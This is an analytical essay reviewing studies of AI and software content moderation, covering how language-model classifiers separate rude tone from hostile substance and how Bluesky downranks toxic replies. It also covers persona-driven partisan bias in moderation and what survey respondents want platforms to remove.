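| f6 | The author criticises, questions or neutrally reports what the text describes |

Fixed thresholds then turned the scores into labels. A text broke a rule if it met these conditions:

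- surface: f1 > 2
- intent: f2 > 3, f3 > 3 and f3 − f6 > 2
- instructions: f2 > 3, and either f4 > 4 or f5 > 4

For example, one commenter wrote that Somali immigrants had failed economically in Canada and were often involved in violent crime, and asked why the country would want more of them. GPT-4.1 scored the comment 8 for harm, 4 for support and 0 for distance. The comment met all three conditions for intent, so its label was "unsafe". Subtracting the distance score (f6) protects people who repeat a hostile statement to condemn it, because they should score high on distance.

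The researchers tested four models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on four datasets. These included a sample of 20,000 comments from Civil Comments and a set OpenAI published for testing moderation.

| Collection and model | Surface recall | Surface accuracy | Intent recall | Intent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
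| Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| OpenAI's set, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI's set, GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On Civil Comments, both models caught more than 90% of the surface violations but no more than a third of the intent violations. Their high accuracy on intent means little because few comments broke that rule. Gemini missed 75% of the intent violations but misclassified only 8% of all comments, so at most about 11% of the comments broke the intent rule.

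The surface rule led to the opposite mistake. Gemini's recall and accuracy imply that it wrongly flagged more than a third of all comments. The rule allowed mild swearing, but at least one model flagged "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day", and at least one flagged a complaint that a *Fast and Furious* film was "a load of shite".

The strongest models were not the best at finding harmful intent. Meta's older Llama 3.1 70B caught 62% of the intent violations on Civil Comments, with an accuracy of 0.89. GPT-5.2 is generally more capable, so its low recall may be because it applied the rule more narrowly rather than because it couldn't recognise hostility.

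### Two rules for the same comment

Testing each rule separately can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model is given a crude joke, a calmly worded threat and an obscene threat. The joke and the obscene threat break the surface rule, and the two threats break the intent rule. If the model flags every comment under both rules, it is right about two of the three comments on each rule, but it gets both rules right only for the obscene threat.

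Zhang and colleagues counted how often a model judged the same text correctly under both the surface and intent rules. On Civil Comments, when the two labels differed, Gemini was right under both rules 72% of the time and GPT-5.2 74%, so the models clearly distinguished between the rules. But intent violations were rare, so most of these comments were probably rude but harmless. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can excuse rudeness when judging intent than that they can recognise polite hostility.

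On OpenAI's set, the models found most of the harmful intent, but they judged both surface and intent correctly for only 54% and 41% of the texts whose two labels differed. Their high recall may be partly due to harmful authors using explicit words.

Some of the published figures for this set are inconsistent, so the pair results are only a rough guide. A model that judges 86% of the texts correctly under each of two rules must judge at least 72% of them correctly under both. GPT-5.2's reported rates were 69% when the labels matched and 41% when they differed, so its overall rate can't exceed 69%.

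The models had more trouble separating harmful intent from usable instructions. When those labels differed on Civil Comments, Gemini applied both rules correctly 25% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 29% of the time. In another collection, a user asked, "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" The question expresses harmful intent but contains no instructions, and Llama flagged it under both rules. A newspaper would probably remove the question anyway, but the mistake matters more if the site tells users which rule they broke or gives different penalties for different violations.

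### How reliable are the labels?

The low recall for intent was measured against labels derived from another model's scores. Five annotators with research backgrounds in language processing checked 200 texts, many chosen because the rules gave different answers. Their majority label matched the derived label on 82% of the texts for surface wording, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions. Pairs of annotators agreed less often, at 70%, 71% and 83% respectively, so the derived labels were reasonable by human standards.

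When violations are rare, even a small share of wrong labels can make a model's recall look much lower than it is. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 comments express harmful intent and all 60 are labeled as violations, but so are 47 (5%) of the other 940. A perfect model would flag only the 60 real violations, so its measured recall would be 60/107, or 56%.

The models' instructions also differed from the formula that produced the labels. The prompt told them to look for authors who endorse or encourage "real-world sensitive behaviours", while the formula only required support for something on a harmful subject. The comment about Somali immigrants is a hostile generalisation, but it doesn't clearly urge anyone to do anything, so a model could call it safe after reading the prompt correctly. No ordinary rule against intolerance would cover another supposed miss, in which a man asked how to encourage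 his wife to gain weight, which they both wanted.

The original Civil Comments labels, which came from human annotators, avoid these problems. By those labels, GPT-5.2 caught 90% of insults and 82% of threats but only 45% of attacks on people's identity. Gemini caught 88%, 72% and 44%. This supports the idea that both models recognise rudeness more reliably than hostility to a group. But Llama caught 75% of insults and 70% of identity attacks, and the small model Qwen2.5 7B did much better on identity attacks than on insults, so not all language models show this gap.

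Zhang and colleagues also repeated the paired test with looser and stricter thresholds and found the same general pattern. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the exact error rates are less useful than the method. A site could run the same kind of test on its own comments, and the whole study cost only about $500 in computing.

### GPT-5.1 on intolerant memes

The meme study by Herrmann and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. Without any special training, GPT-5.1 was right about intolerance on 81% of the memes and about incivility on 74%. However, intolerance was also less common than incivility, which made it easier to guess. Calling every meme tolerant would be correct 63% of the time, and calling every meme civil 56%. GPT-5.1 did better than both of these guesses by 18 percentage points.

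GPT-5.1's results on intolerance match those of a rule that identifies rude memes perfectly and ignores substance. Most of the intolerant memes were also rude, so the results don't show that the model judged substance apart from tone.

| | Accuracy | Intolerant memes missed | Tolerant memes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, asked about intolerance | 81% | 16% | 21% |
| Perfect tone rule | 81% | 16% | 21% |

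The match may be a coincidence. GPT-5.1 was far from perfect at identifying incivility, so it probably reached these figures by making different mistakes than the tone rule. But the totals would look the same if it had caught every uncivil intolerant meme and missed every civil one. To rule that out, researchers would need to report its recall on the civil but intolerant memes alone. These made up only 6% of the sample, or about 120 memes, so the estimate would be imprecise.

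### Training on separate labels

Developers can also teach a model to distinguish tone from substance by training it on separate labels for each. *It's Not Just Hate* (Bianchi, Hills and colleagues, 2022) did this with 40,136 British and American tweets about immigration. Ten trained students labelled the tweets for four kinds of incivility (profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination) and two kinds of intolerance (discrimination and hostility). They met to discuss disagreements until they reached a consensus. They labelled "FUCK ICE!", a tweet about the American immigration agency, as uncivil but not intolerant.

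The researchers then trained several small language models to predict the six labels and the two broader categories. The best had an average F1 of 0.77, with every label weighted equally. On the same tweets, two existing detectors of hate or offensive language did reasonably well on discrimination but poorly on hostility and all four kinds of incivility. The new models also did well on a separate collection of tweets about immigrants and women, with F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.65, compared with 0.52 for an earlier model trained on that collection.

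This was good evidence that a classifier can learn tone and substance as separate labels. It was weaker evidence about polite intolerance, because the researchers selected about 60% of their sample by using Perspective to find more toxic tweets. Intolerant tweets with low toxicity scores were less likely to be included, so the models had fewer of them to learn from. The overall F1 doesn't show how many of those tweets the models caught.

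Herrmann and colleagues applied a similar approach to memes. They trained two open models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, on the old "hateful" label, on new labels for incivility (tone) and intolerance (substance), or on all three. They also tested whether a model trained on one set of labels could predict the other. Qwen learned a good deal about substance from the old label, but less about tone. Its accuracy on intolerance was about the same after training on the old label (78%) as on the new ones (76%), but its accuracy on incivility was lower (70% compared with 77%).

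The paper's main finding is that separate labels made the models' mistakes more balanced. Balance here is the share of violations missed minus the false positive rate, so zero means the two rates are equal.

| Model | Labels used for training and testing | Violations missed | Harmless memes flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Hateful | 75% | 1% | 0.74 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Intolerant | 52% | 9% | 0.42 |
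| Qwen2.5-VL | Hateful | 58% | 4% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Intolerant | 36% | 9% | 0.28 |

The difference fell for both models, but the test changed along with the training. One version was scored on finding "hateful" memes and the other on finding intolerant ones. Intolerance may have been easier to detect, or the models may have flagged it more readily. A fair comparison would require scoring both versions against the same labels.

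A more even balance between missed violations and wrongful flags isn't always better either. Suppose LLaVA had these error rates on a site where 50 of 1,000 comments break the rules. The version trained on intolerance would catch about 11 more violations than the other but wrongly flag 76 more harmless comments. That would be worth it only if a missed violation were more than six times as bad as a wrongful removal. Moving a classifier's threshold makes the same kind of trade without new labels.

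### Rules that contradict a model's habits

A model that has learned to treat insults as bad may keep flagging them even when a site's rules allow them. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested more than 20 models on this problem. They wrote rules for four imaginary sites and asked each model to apply all four sets to 2,000 texts. The rules for shopping reviews forbid insults of any kind. The rules for an esports chat forbid insults about gender, hatred based on religion or sexual orientation, and discrimination over disability, but allow everything else.

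OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules but 0.51 under the esports rules. The researchers suspect that models react to words that sound toxic even when the rule permits them. That is plausible, but precision also falls when there are fewer violations to find, and general insults, the most common violation in the collection, break the shopping rules but not the esports rules.

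A model that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 25% of everything else has a precision of 0.72 if 45% of the texts break a rule. If 25% do, its precision falls to 0.52, although the model is no worse at following the rule. The false positive rate on permitted insults would test the researchers' explanation better than precision does.

The labels are also limited because a committee of three language models produced them, and people decided only the cases on which all three disagreed. The researchers also used a language model to merge short texts into longer ones with several violations, so the collection doesn't resemble an ordinary comment section.

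Longer reasoning didn't reliably help the models follow changing rules. With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek-V3.1's average F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.65, but GLM-4.5's fell from 0.57 to 0.55. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 of six models by 0.03, and by 0.07 under the rules for a coding forum. A site can try adding examples cheaply before paying for a larger model.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to list every violation in a text. The models were good at spotting common violations, such as insults, but often missed rarer ones in the same text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 was 0.79 when the researchers pooled all violations, but 0.54 when rare types counted as much as common ones. If a comment both insults another reader and attacks disabled people, a model might record only the insult, and a site that removes comments only for harmful substance would then leave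 it up.

### Models built to follow a written policy

Chakrabarti and colleagues tried to fix this problem by training CoPE, a small model, on contradictory policies. They tested it on texts and policy versions that it had not seen in training.

| Test | CoPE's F1 | GPT-4o's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Hate speech, public Ethos dataset | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 |
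| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 |

The toxicity policies covered only incivility towards other people in the conversation, so the toxicity row mostly measures tone. CoPE was about equally good at finding hate speech and incivility, while GPT-4o was better at finding hate speech than incivility. On harassment, GPT-4o had no false positives but caught only 17% of the violations.

CoPE has about nine billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which the researchers estimate is about 1% of the size of the largest models. It can run on a single consumer graphics card and returns an answer in less than a fifth of a second, so a newspaper could use it to check every comment once for tone and once for substance without much delay.

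These results come from the company that makes CoPE, and GPT-4o is now an old model to compare it with. The researchers also used unusually clear policies. They had a language model reword each policy, labeled texts under both versions with a GPT-4-based tool, and read the texts whose labels differed. They then revised the policy and repeated the process until the two versions gave nearly the same labels. CoPE may do worse with the vaguer rules that many sites use.

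The policies also left out anything that depended on whether a claim was true or what the person making it intended, so CoPE's scores are no evidence that it could catch the polite falsehood in the measles thread. A rule that refers to attached medical guidance would give the model the relevant facts, but someone would still have to test how well the model used them.

OpenAI recommends its policy-following model, gpt-oss-safeguard, when a site has too few labelled examples of a subtle subject to train a good classifier, or when explanations matter more than speed. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* includes safety tests of the model as a chatbot, but OpenAI ran those in case people misused it that way, and they don't measure how well it moderates.

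OpenAI also ran an internal moderation test that gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. According to CometAPI's *GPT-OSS-Safeguard*, the larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's much larger general model gpt-5-thinking. The scores are low partly because the standard is strict. If a model was right 86% of the time under each of five policies and its mistakes were unrelated, it would be right under all five only 47% of the time.

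A two-score rule has a milder version of the same problem. If a moderator is 90% accurate on each of tone and substance, and its mistakes are unrelated, only 81% of comments will get two correct scores. TechInformed also reports that classifiers trained on large labelled collections can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on some complex risks. A site that already has years of moderators' decisions might do better to train its own classifier.

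### Political personas

A model can separate substance from tone and still judge substance unfairly. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models imitate personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Each model took a 62-question political test in the role of many different personas, and the researchers selected 400 with extreme results. The model then moderated the same set of posts in the role of each selected persona.

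The personas hardly affected overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B correctly classified 80.8% of posts in a general hate speech collection without a persona and 81.3% with one. But the persona's politics made a large difference on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had classed as hateful. The table gives the share of these posts that Llama 3.1 70B flagged.

| Target of the attack | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
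|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

The personas judged the same posts, so the posts' tone can't explain the differences. Personas on both sides were more likely to notice attacks on their own side. Qwen2.5-32B had a similar bias, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B didn't. Its left-wing personas flagged more attacks whoever the target was. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at adopting an ideology and therefore more partisan, though they tested too few models to be sure.

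The collection contained no harmless political posts, so the study can't show whether the personas also flagged fair criticism of their own side. It also compares extreme personas with one another, so it doesn't show which side a model favours without a persona. Few sites would tell an AI moderator to think like a communist or a nationalist, but a site might tell it that it works for a progressive parenting forum or a conservative newspaper. Such a description might have a much weaker effect, but a test of overall accuracy could still miss it. The site could check for this effect by having the model moderate attacks on each party with and without the description.

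### Software and professionals in a working comment section

Most of these studies compare models' judgments with labels that researchers or other models produced. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared the decisions that software and professional moderators made on real comments at AOL, an American news site. OpenWeb, which runs AOL's comment sections, supplied the data. OpenWeb's system combines several signals, including Perspective. It either publishes a comment and sends it to a moderator to check, or holds it until a moderator approves it.

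The study covers ten comments, two in each of five categories. The software and the professionals made the same decisions about both personal attacks and both violent comments. Their decisions differed on one sexually explicit comment, one comment that exposed private information, and both examples of hate speech. The software published one of the hate speech comments, which a professional then blocked, and held the other, which a professional then published.

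This fits the idea that software handles open rudeness better than hostility to a group, but ten comments are far too few to establish it. Even if the four disagreements were random, there was a 62% chance that at least one category would have both of its comments in dispute. Each comment also received only one professional decision, and another moderator might have decided differently. Barnoy also looked at how 863 registered users had judged the same comments, and they split almost evenly over the hate speech comment that the software held and the professional published.

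## What tone rules do to a discussion, and what users want removed

Accuracy tests compare a moderator's decisions with labels someone has assigned. They can't show how those decisions affect a discussion, such as whether quieter people start to speak or some subjects disappear. The social network Bluesky has used something close to a tone rule on live conversations since October 2025, but it hasn't published enough to answer either question.

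### Bluesky's hidden replies

Bluesky already let readers filter posts that its staff had labelled rude. In October 2025 it added software that looks for replies that are "toxic, spammy, off-topic, or posted in bad faith". Bluesky's *Progress Update* (2025) explains that the software leaves these replies up but ranks them lower in threads, search results and notifications. Most readers need an extra click to see them. Replies from accounts a reader follows stay visible to that reader, even if the software classifies them as toxic.

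Bluesky chose this design partly because it expected mistakes, and readers can still open a reply that the software hid wrongly.

Of Bluesky's four grounds for hiding a reply, toxicity is mostly about tone, but a moderator has to read the conversation to know what is off-topic and usually has to look at a person's conduct to infer bad faith. According to PPC Land's *bluesky tests new features to improve reply quality and user control*, the company gave no technical details about the model or its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much tone affects the ranking. The reply software has to make much the same judgment as moderators applying the "rude" label, which Bluesky leaves to humans because, it says, judging rudeness requires an understanding of context, intent and cultural norms.

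The exemption for followed accounts protects friends who insult each other as a joke, but it does little for people who reply to politicians. Few readers of a prime minister's post follow a stranger who replies to it, so nearly all of them would need the extra click to see the reply. The stranger's own followers would still see it as usual, so the stranger might not learn for some time that it was hidden from everyone else.

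Bluesky says that daily reports of anti-social behaviour fell by about 79% after it introduced the software. This is some evidence that the software hides much of what people used to report, but it is almost no help in estimating how many harmless replies the software also hides.

Suppose readers send 1,000 reports a day about replies. The software then hides the replies responsible for 900 of those reports, and only 12% of the people who would have seen them click to look. About 108 of the 900 reports still arrive, along with the other 100, so the total falls by 79%, to 208. The total would be about the same if the software also hid 50,000 harmless replies, because people seldom report those. People do sometimes report opinions they merely dislike, and hiding those would make the result look even better.

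Other changes could have contributed to the fall. In late 2025 Bluesky expanded its reporting form from 6 broad categories to 39 specific reasons, replacing "anti-social behaviour" with narrower choices such as trolling, hate speech and targeted harassment. The company matched the old reports to the new categories, but it doesn't explain how it did this for the 79% figure. It also introduced its strike system in November. Reports of all kinds fell by 50.9% relative to the number of active users between January and December, which Bluesky attributes partly to a backlog at the start of the year and partly to extra staff working on spam.

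Bluesky could get a better answer by turning the ranking off in a random tenth of threads and comparing them with the rest. It could measure false positives by having people judge a random sample of hidden replies without telling them what the software decided.

### The replies to Canada's prime minister

One Bluesky user complained that the app had hidden mild criticism of Canada's prime minister. If the software hid the comments because they were critical, it was suppressing political opinion and not just rudeness. But the user only inferred the cause, and others are possible. Since 2024, anyone who starts a thread has been able to hide replies to it, so the prime minister's staff could have hidden these. Bluesky was also developing a system that prioritizes replies from people in a reader's "social neighborhood", which would tend to push down strangers' replies whatever their tone.

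Replies can also go missing for no obvious reason. anderegg.ca's *a bluesky mystery* (2025) describes a reply recommending an old DOS game in a thread about the first video game that scared people. The writer then couldn't find the reply in the thread on Bluesky's website. This happened in August, two months before the reply experiment began.

Paul Frazee, who works on the Bluesky app, used his blog, pfrazee, to respond to wider criticism of the changes, but he didn't discuss the prime minister's replies. He wrote that the complaint that resonated most with him was that the changes felt "paternalistic". Bluesky had first tried to give users their own tools, including blocklists and independent labels, but people kept telling the company they had a bad time in the replies. A label affects only the readers who subscribe to it, and many users never find the other tools. Some users who find them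 hesitate to delete a post or turn off replies, because others treat this as admitting defeat.

Frazee also described an alternative that Bluesky had considered, in which users would appoint a "personal moderator" for replies to their own posts. The moderator's decisions would apply to everyone who reads those replies. This would give users a choice of moderators but also let a politician choose one that hides criticism. Frazee promised that Bluesky would reverse any change that failed.

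Bluesky could answer complaints like the one about the prime minister by telling people when it has downranked their replies and why. These notices would fit naturally in the inbox it began testing in October 2026, where users can follow their reports and account strikes (Campbell, 2026, *Bluesky now has a dedicated 'moderation inbox'*). Ranking can also be public. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes a feed on Bluesky, announced in September 2026, that shows readers every step of its ranking. Spammers could exploit some of that detail if Bluesky published it for replies, but they would learn much less from a notice about a single reply.

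### Does hostility drive people away?

Bluesky hides toxic replies mainly because it believes that hostility makes people stop posting, which is also why Jigsaw built Perspective. Harassment, trolling and intolerance were among Bluesky users' top complaints in 2023 and 2024. These complaints show that users dislike hostility, but those users may still stay and argue.

Research on the effects of incivility is mixed. Pradel and colleagues cite earlier studies that link incivility and intolerance to retaliation, closed-mindedness and fear among minorities, and others in which incivility made people more interested in politics or more willing to take part. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (Lasser, Herderich and colleagues, 2023) cites a growing literature in which hateful discussion reduces engagement, but also evidence that emotional arousal can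 increase it. It notes that networks with little moderation, such as Gab and Parler, have tended to remain small. That is weak evidence, because those networks also differ from larger ones in their politics and age.

A randomised experiment can separate the effect of hostility from such differences. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) cites one in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the sites, but their own posts became less toxic.

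This result is evidence against the idea that hostility drives away the average user, but it doesn't show that hostility is harmless. Someone may spend longer reading a thread because two people are fighting in it, yet be less willing to join in. The targets of a hostile comment are also a small share of its readers, so total time on the site might rise even if they left. A newspaper that wants more readers to comment should therefore count how many different people post, and how many come back after receiving a rude reply.

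### Anger in German Twitter discussions

Hostility may also make the rest of a discussion worse, even if nobody leaves. Lasser and colleagues examined 130,127 German Twitter discussions from 2015 to 2018, containing about 1.15 million tweets. Each began with a tweet from a politician, journalist, blogger or news organisation. Many were about the arrival of large numbers of refugees. Two organised groups took part: Reconquista Germanica, which supported the anti-immigration party AfD, and Reconquista Internet, which formed to oppose it.

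The researchers mainly wanted to know which kinds of tweet tended to precede more hate. They trained classifiers on human judgments to estimate whether each tweet contained hate speech, insulted someone, or mentioned the writer's own group or another group. They used another team's classifier to estimate the emotions each tweet expressed.

Anger could precede hate without causing it. For example, a terrorist attack could lead people to post angry tweets in the morning and hateful ones in the evening. To try to account for this, Lasser and colleagues matched people who had written similar tweets in similar discussions, only some of whom then received an angry reply, and compared what they wrote next. They also used statistical models to follow 3,569 longer discussions and 1,461 days of tweets. These models predict the level of hate from its own recent levels and from earlier features of the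 discussion, such as how angry it was. The researchers treat only the matched comparisons as estimates of cause and effect.

In the matched comparisons, people who received an angry reply were more likely to write something hateful next. Anger also preceded more hate in the longer discussions. Matching can only adjust for what the researchers measured, so the two groups might still have differed in some other way. But the finding agrees with the Reddit study by Hickey and colleagues, in which toxic replies attracted more toxic responses.

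There was one exception. When Reconquista Internet was active, angry days preceded *less* hate in the long run. Lasser and colleagues suggest that "righteous anger" at the other side's hate speech may have discouraged it for a while. The result would fit the argument that anger can be useful, but it comes from the models that can't establish causes.

Even if anger causes later hate, that alone doesn't justify a tone rule. Enthusiasm and pride also tended to precede more hate in the long run, perhaps because people used them to rally their own side. Mentioning one's own group or another group did too, often even when the mention was friendly. A site that discouraged everything associated with later hate would have to discourage much political discussion. Politeness didn't reliably calm discussions either. "Constructive" replies, such as those offering facts or asking sincere questions, made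 the next tweet more toxic in the matched comparisons, though they sometimes preceded less toxicity over longer periods. Plain opinions without insults had the best results, whether or not the writer supported them with facts.

The study can't show whether rude tone or hostile substance does more harm. The researchers left insults out of their main models because insults so often appeared alongside statements that excluded another group. The correlation was 0.74 across tweets and 0.91 across days, where 1 would be perfect. In these discussions, a rule against insults and a rule against exclusion would have flagged many of the same tweets, so a calmer discussion afterwards could have resulted from fewer insults or from less exclusion.

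### Topics that disappear with toxic posts

An evenly applied ban on profanity can remove more of one group's opinions than another's. Similarly, deleting tweets with high toxicity scores can remove more of the discussion of some topics, such as racism, than of others if people swear more about them. Habibi and colleagues measured this effect in 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of American users.

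They first used a language model to turn each tweet into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Tweets with similar meanings have similar numbers, so the whole collection resembles a cloud of points. The researchers then deleted every tweet above a chosen Perspective score and compared the cloud before and after. To do this, they used the Bhattacharyya distance, which for bell-shaped clouds is

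distance = ⅛(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln[det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the clouds before and after the deletions, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how widely each cloud spreads in every direction, and Σ is the average of Σ₁ and Σ₂. The first term grows when the centre moves, which would happen if the average tweet changed its subject. The second grows when the spread changes, for example because the deletions removed unusual tweets. If neither changes, the distance is zero.

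In one dimension, moving the centre by half a standard deviation without changing the spread gives a distance of 0.25/8, or about 0.03. Halving the variance without moving the centre gives ½ ln(0.75/√0.5), also about 0.03.

With a threshold of 0.8, the rule deleted 3% of the tweets and produced a distance of about 0.07. Deleting the same number of tweets at random had no measurable effect. For comparison, the researchers sorted the tweets into 67 topics and deleted whole topics at random. They had to delete four topics, about 6% of the tweets, to change the cloud as much as the toxicity rule had with half as many deletions. The topics that lost the largest shares of their tweets included insults against politicians, racism, Donald Trump, Nazis, the police and Black Lives Matter. The result was nearly the same without the tweets about insults.

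Some of the distance might come from the rude words rather than the topics. Habibi and colleagues tried to rule this out by taking each tweet's embedding and subtracting the average embedding of tweets with similar toxicity scores. The distance hardly changed. But this only removes differences in the average embedding, and about 96% of the original distance came from changes in the spread. Toxic tweets could still be unusually varied because people have many ways of being rude. The list of topics is therefore more convincing evidence that subjects disappeared.

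A large distance isn't necessarily bad, because the measure doesn't account for whether a deleted tweet was valuable. Deleting a thousand calls for violence could distort the cloud as much as deleting a thousand complaints about the police. A perfect substance rule would distort it too, because intolerant posts cluster around certain subjects. The researchers also assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, but some people would learn to avoid deletion by swearing less.

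The measure is most useful for comparing rules. If two rules catch the same number of threats but one removes far more of the discussion of policing, a site has a good reason to prefer the other. Before using the formula, a site can simply list its main topics and calculate the share of each that its moderator removes.

### Rewording instead of removing

A site can reword rude posts to try to remove the rudeness but keep the topic. Habibi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.5. The average score of those tweets fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Rewriting the tweets distorted the cloud less than deleting them did.

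Rewording helped least with the most toxic tweets. Many of these contained only insults, so there was little else to preserve, and rewording them changed the cloud about as much as deleting them did. Rewording was more useful at lower thresholds, which included more tweets that contained a point as well as an insult, like the angry correction in the measles thread.

The test doesn't show that the rewritten tweets kept their original meaning. Two sentences can have similar embeddings even when one makes a weaker accusation, and people who have reason to be angry may not want software to soften what they say. A site can avoid some of these problems by showing the new version to the writer, who can accept, edit or reject it.

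A bigger danger is that rewording can make extremism polite enough to pass a tone rule. If a model removed only the insults from the rude attack in the measles thread, it would leave a courteous call to exclude migrant children from schools. The site needs to judge the substance first and offer a rewording only if the comment passes.

Bluesky lets users do their own rewording in one narrow case. Users can make lists of accounts, and some gave their lists abusive names. Moderators used to take these lists down, which destroyed their owners' work. Since April 2025, when someone reports a list, software checks its name and description and hides the list if they are toxic. The owner can change the wording and appeal, and Bluesky then restores the list. This suits lists because the owner can remove the insult without changing which accounts are listed. In an angry comment, the insult is harder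 to separate from the substance.

Software can also prompt people before they post. *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (Su, Zierau and colleagues, 2025) tested a dashboard that showed people either the emotional tone of their own drafts or the emotions in other people's messages. Of the project's 211 participants, 103 joined the main experiment, a simulated discussion about abortion, and the rest took part only in preliminary studies. Those who saw the dashboard wrote less hate speech but expressed more anger, fear and sadness. The effects were modest and the groups were small. If the result holds up, it suggests that people can become less hateful without becoming calmer, so a site that measured only tone might conclude that the dashboard had failed.

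### Incivility, intolerance and threats

Sites often justify moderation by saying that users want it. Pradel and colleagues tested this with survey experiments on American adults. Each participant saw one randomly chosen social media post and chose whether a platform should leave it alone, add a warning label, show it to fewer people, remove it or suspend the writer's account.

The first experiment had 5,130 participants and used posts about gay and transgender people, billionaires or the driver of a pickup truck with Christian bumper stickers. The second had 3,734 participants and used posts about Democrats or Republicans. Some posts only disapproved of the target. Others added rude language, intolerance or a threat, such as a promise to punch the next one "in the face". The table shows, in percentage points, how much each addition increased the share of participants who wanted the platform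 to act.

| Target | Incivility | Intolerance | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social groups | 19.3 | 19.2 | 41.9 |
| Democrats or Republicans | 21–22 | 21–22 | 52 |

When participants decided whether a platform should act, threats mattered about twice as much as incivility or intolerance. On average, they treated incivility and intolerance alike, although most could tell them apart when asked to describe the posts. This doesn't support theorists such as Papacharissi and Rossini, who consider intolerance much worse. It doesn't support defenders of tone rules either, because most participants wanted no action against incivility or intolerance.

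Demand for action differed widely from the average depending on the target. Across all the attacks, 58.2% of participants wanted some action when the target was LGBTQ, compared with 36% for the Christian driver and 21.4% for billionaires. Intolerance increased demand more than incivility did when the target was LGBTQ, but less than incivility did when the targets were billionaires. That makes some sense, since rules against discrimination don't usually protect billionaires.

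Even when the targets were LGBTQ people, few respondents wanted severe penalties for anything short of a threat. About 11% chose to remove the uncivil post, and about the same share chose to remove the intolerant one. Half wanted no action on intolerant posts with wording such as "your kind is not welcome here". When the post contained a threat, a narrow majority wanted either the post removed (about 25%) or the account suspended (27%). For threats against the Christian driver, only 6% chose downranking, the method Bluesky later adopted for toxic replies, while 25% preferred a warning label.

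These experiments provide less evidence about polite intolerance. The mildest post about gay people said that Hollywood should stop "pushing stories about gay couples". Many participants in the first experiment described such posts as intolerant, although they were meant as a calm comparison, so the experiment may have underestimated the effect of intolerance. The second experiment largely avoided this problem because most participants considered its calm posts civil. Incivility and intolerance still had about the same effect.

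The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and included a larger share of Democrats than the country does. Democrats were generally more willing to moderate, so a representative sample would probably have wanted even less action. The researchers repeated the LGBTQ experiment with 1,200 people two weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter and got much the same result. All the participants were American, and people in countries with stricter speech laws might answer differently.

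Reports on Bluesky also come from a small minority of users. In 2025, about 3% submitted all of its nearly 10 million reports. But people who don't report a post may still want it removed. Pradel and colleagues cite research in which frequent targets of abuse had learned to cope with it and no longer bothered to report it, and in which video game players considered abuse a normal part of playing.

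A majority's tolerance for abuse is also weak evidence of how much the targets of abuse can bear. Someone who sees one insult in a survey may reasonably shrug it off, while someone who receives fifty in a day may stop posting. The second experiment offers a partial check, because many participants belonged to the party under attack. They were not much more likely to want action when the post attacked their own party than when it attacked the other one. The check is only partial because sharing a party with the target is very different from being the person threatened.
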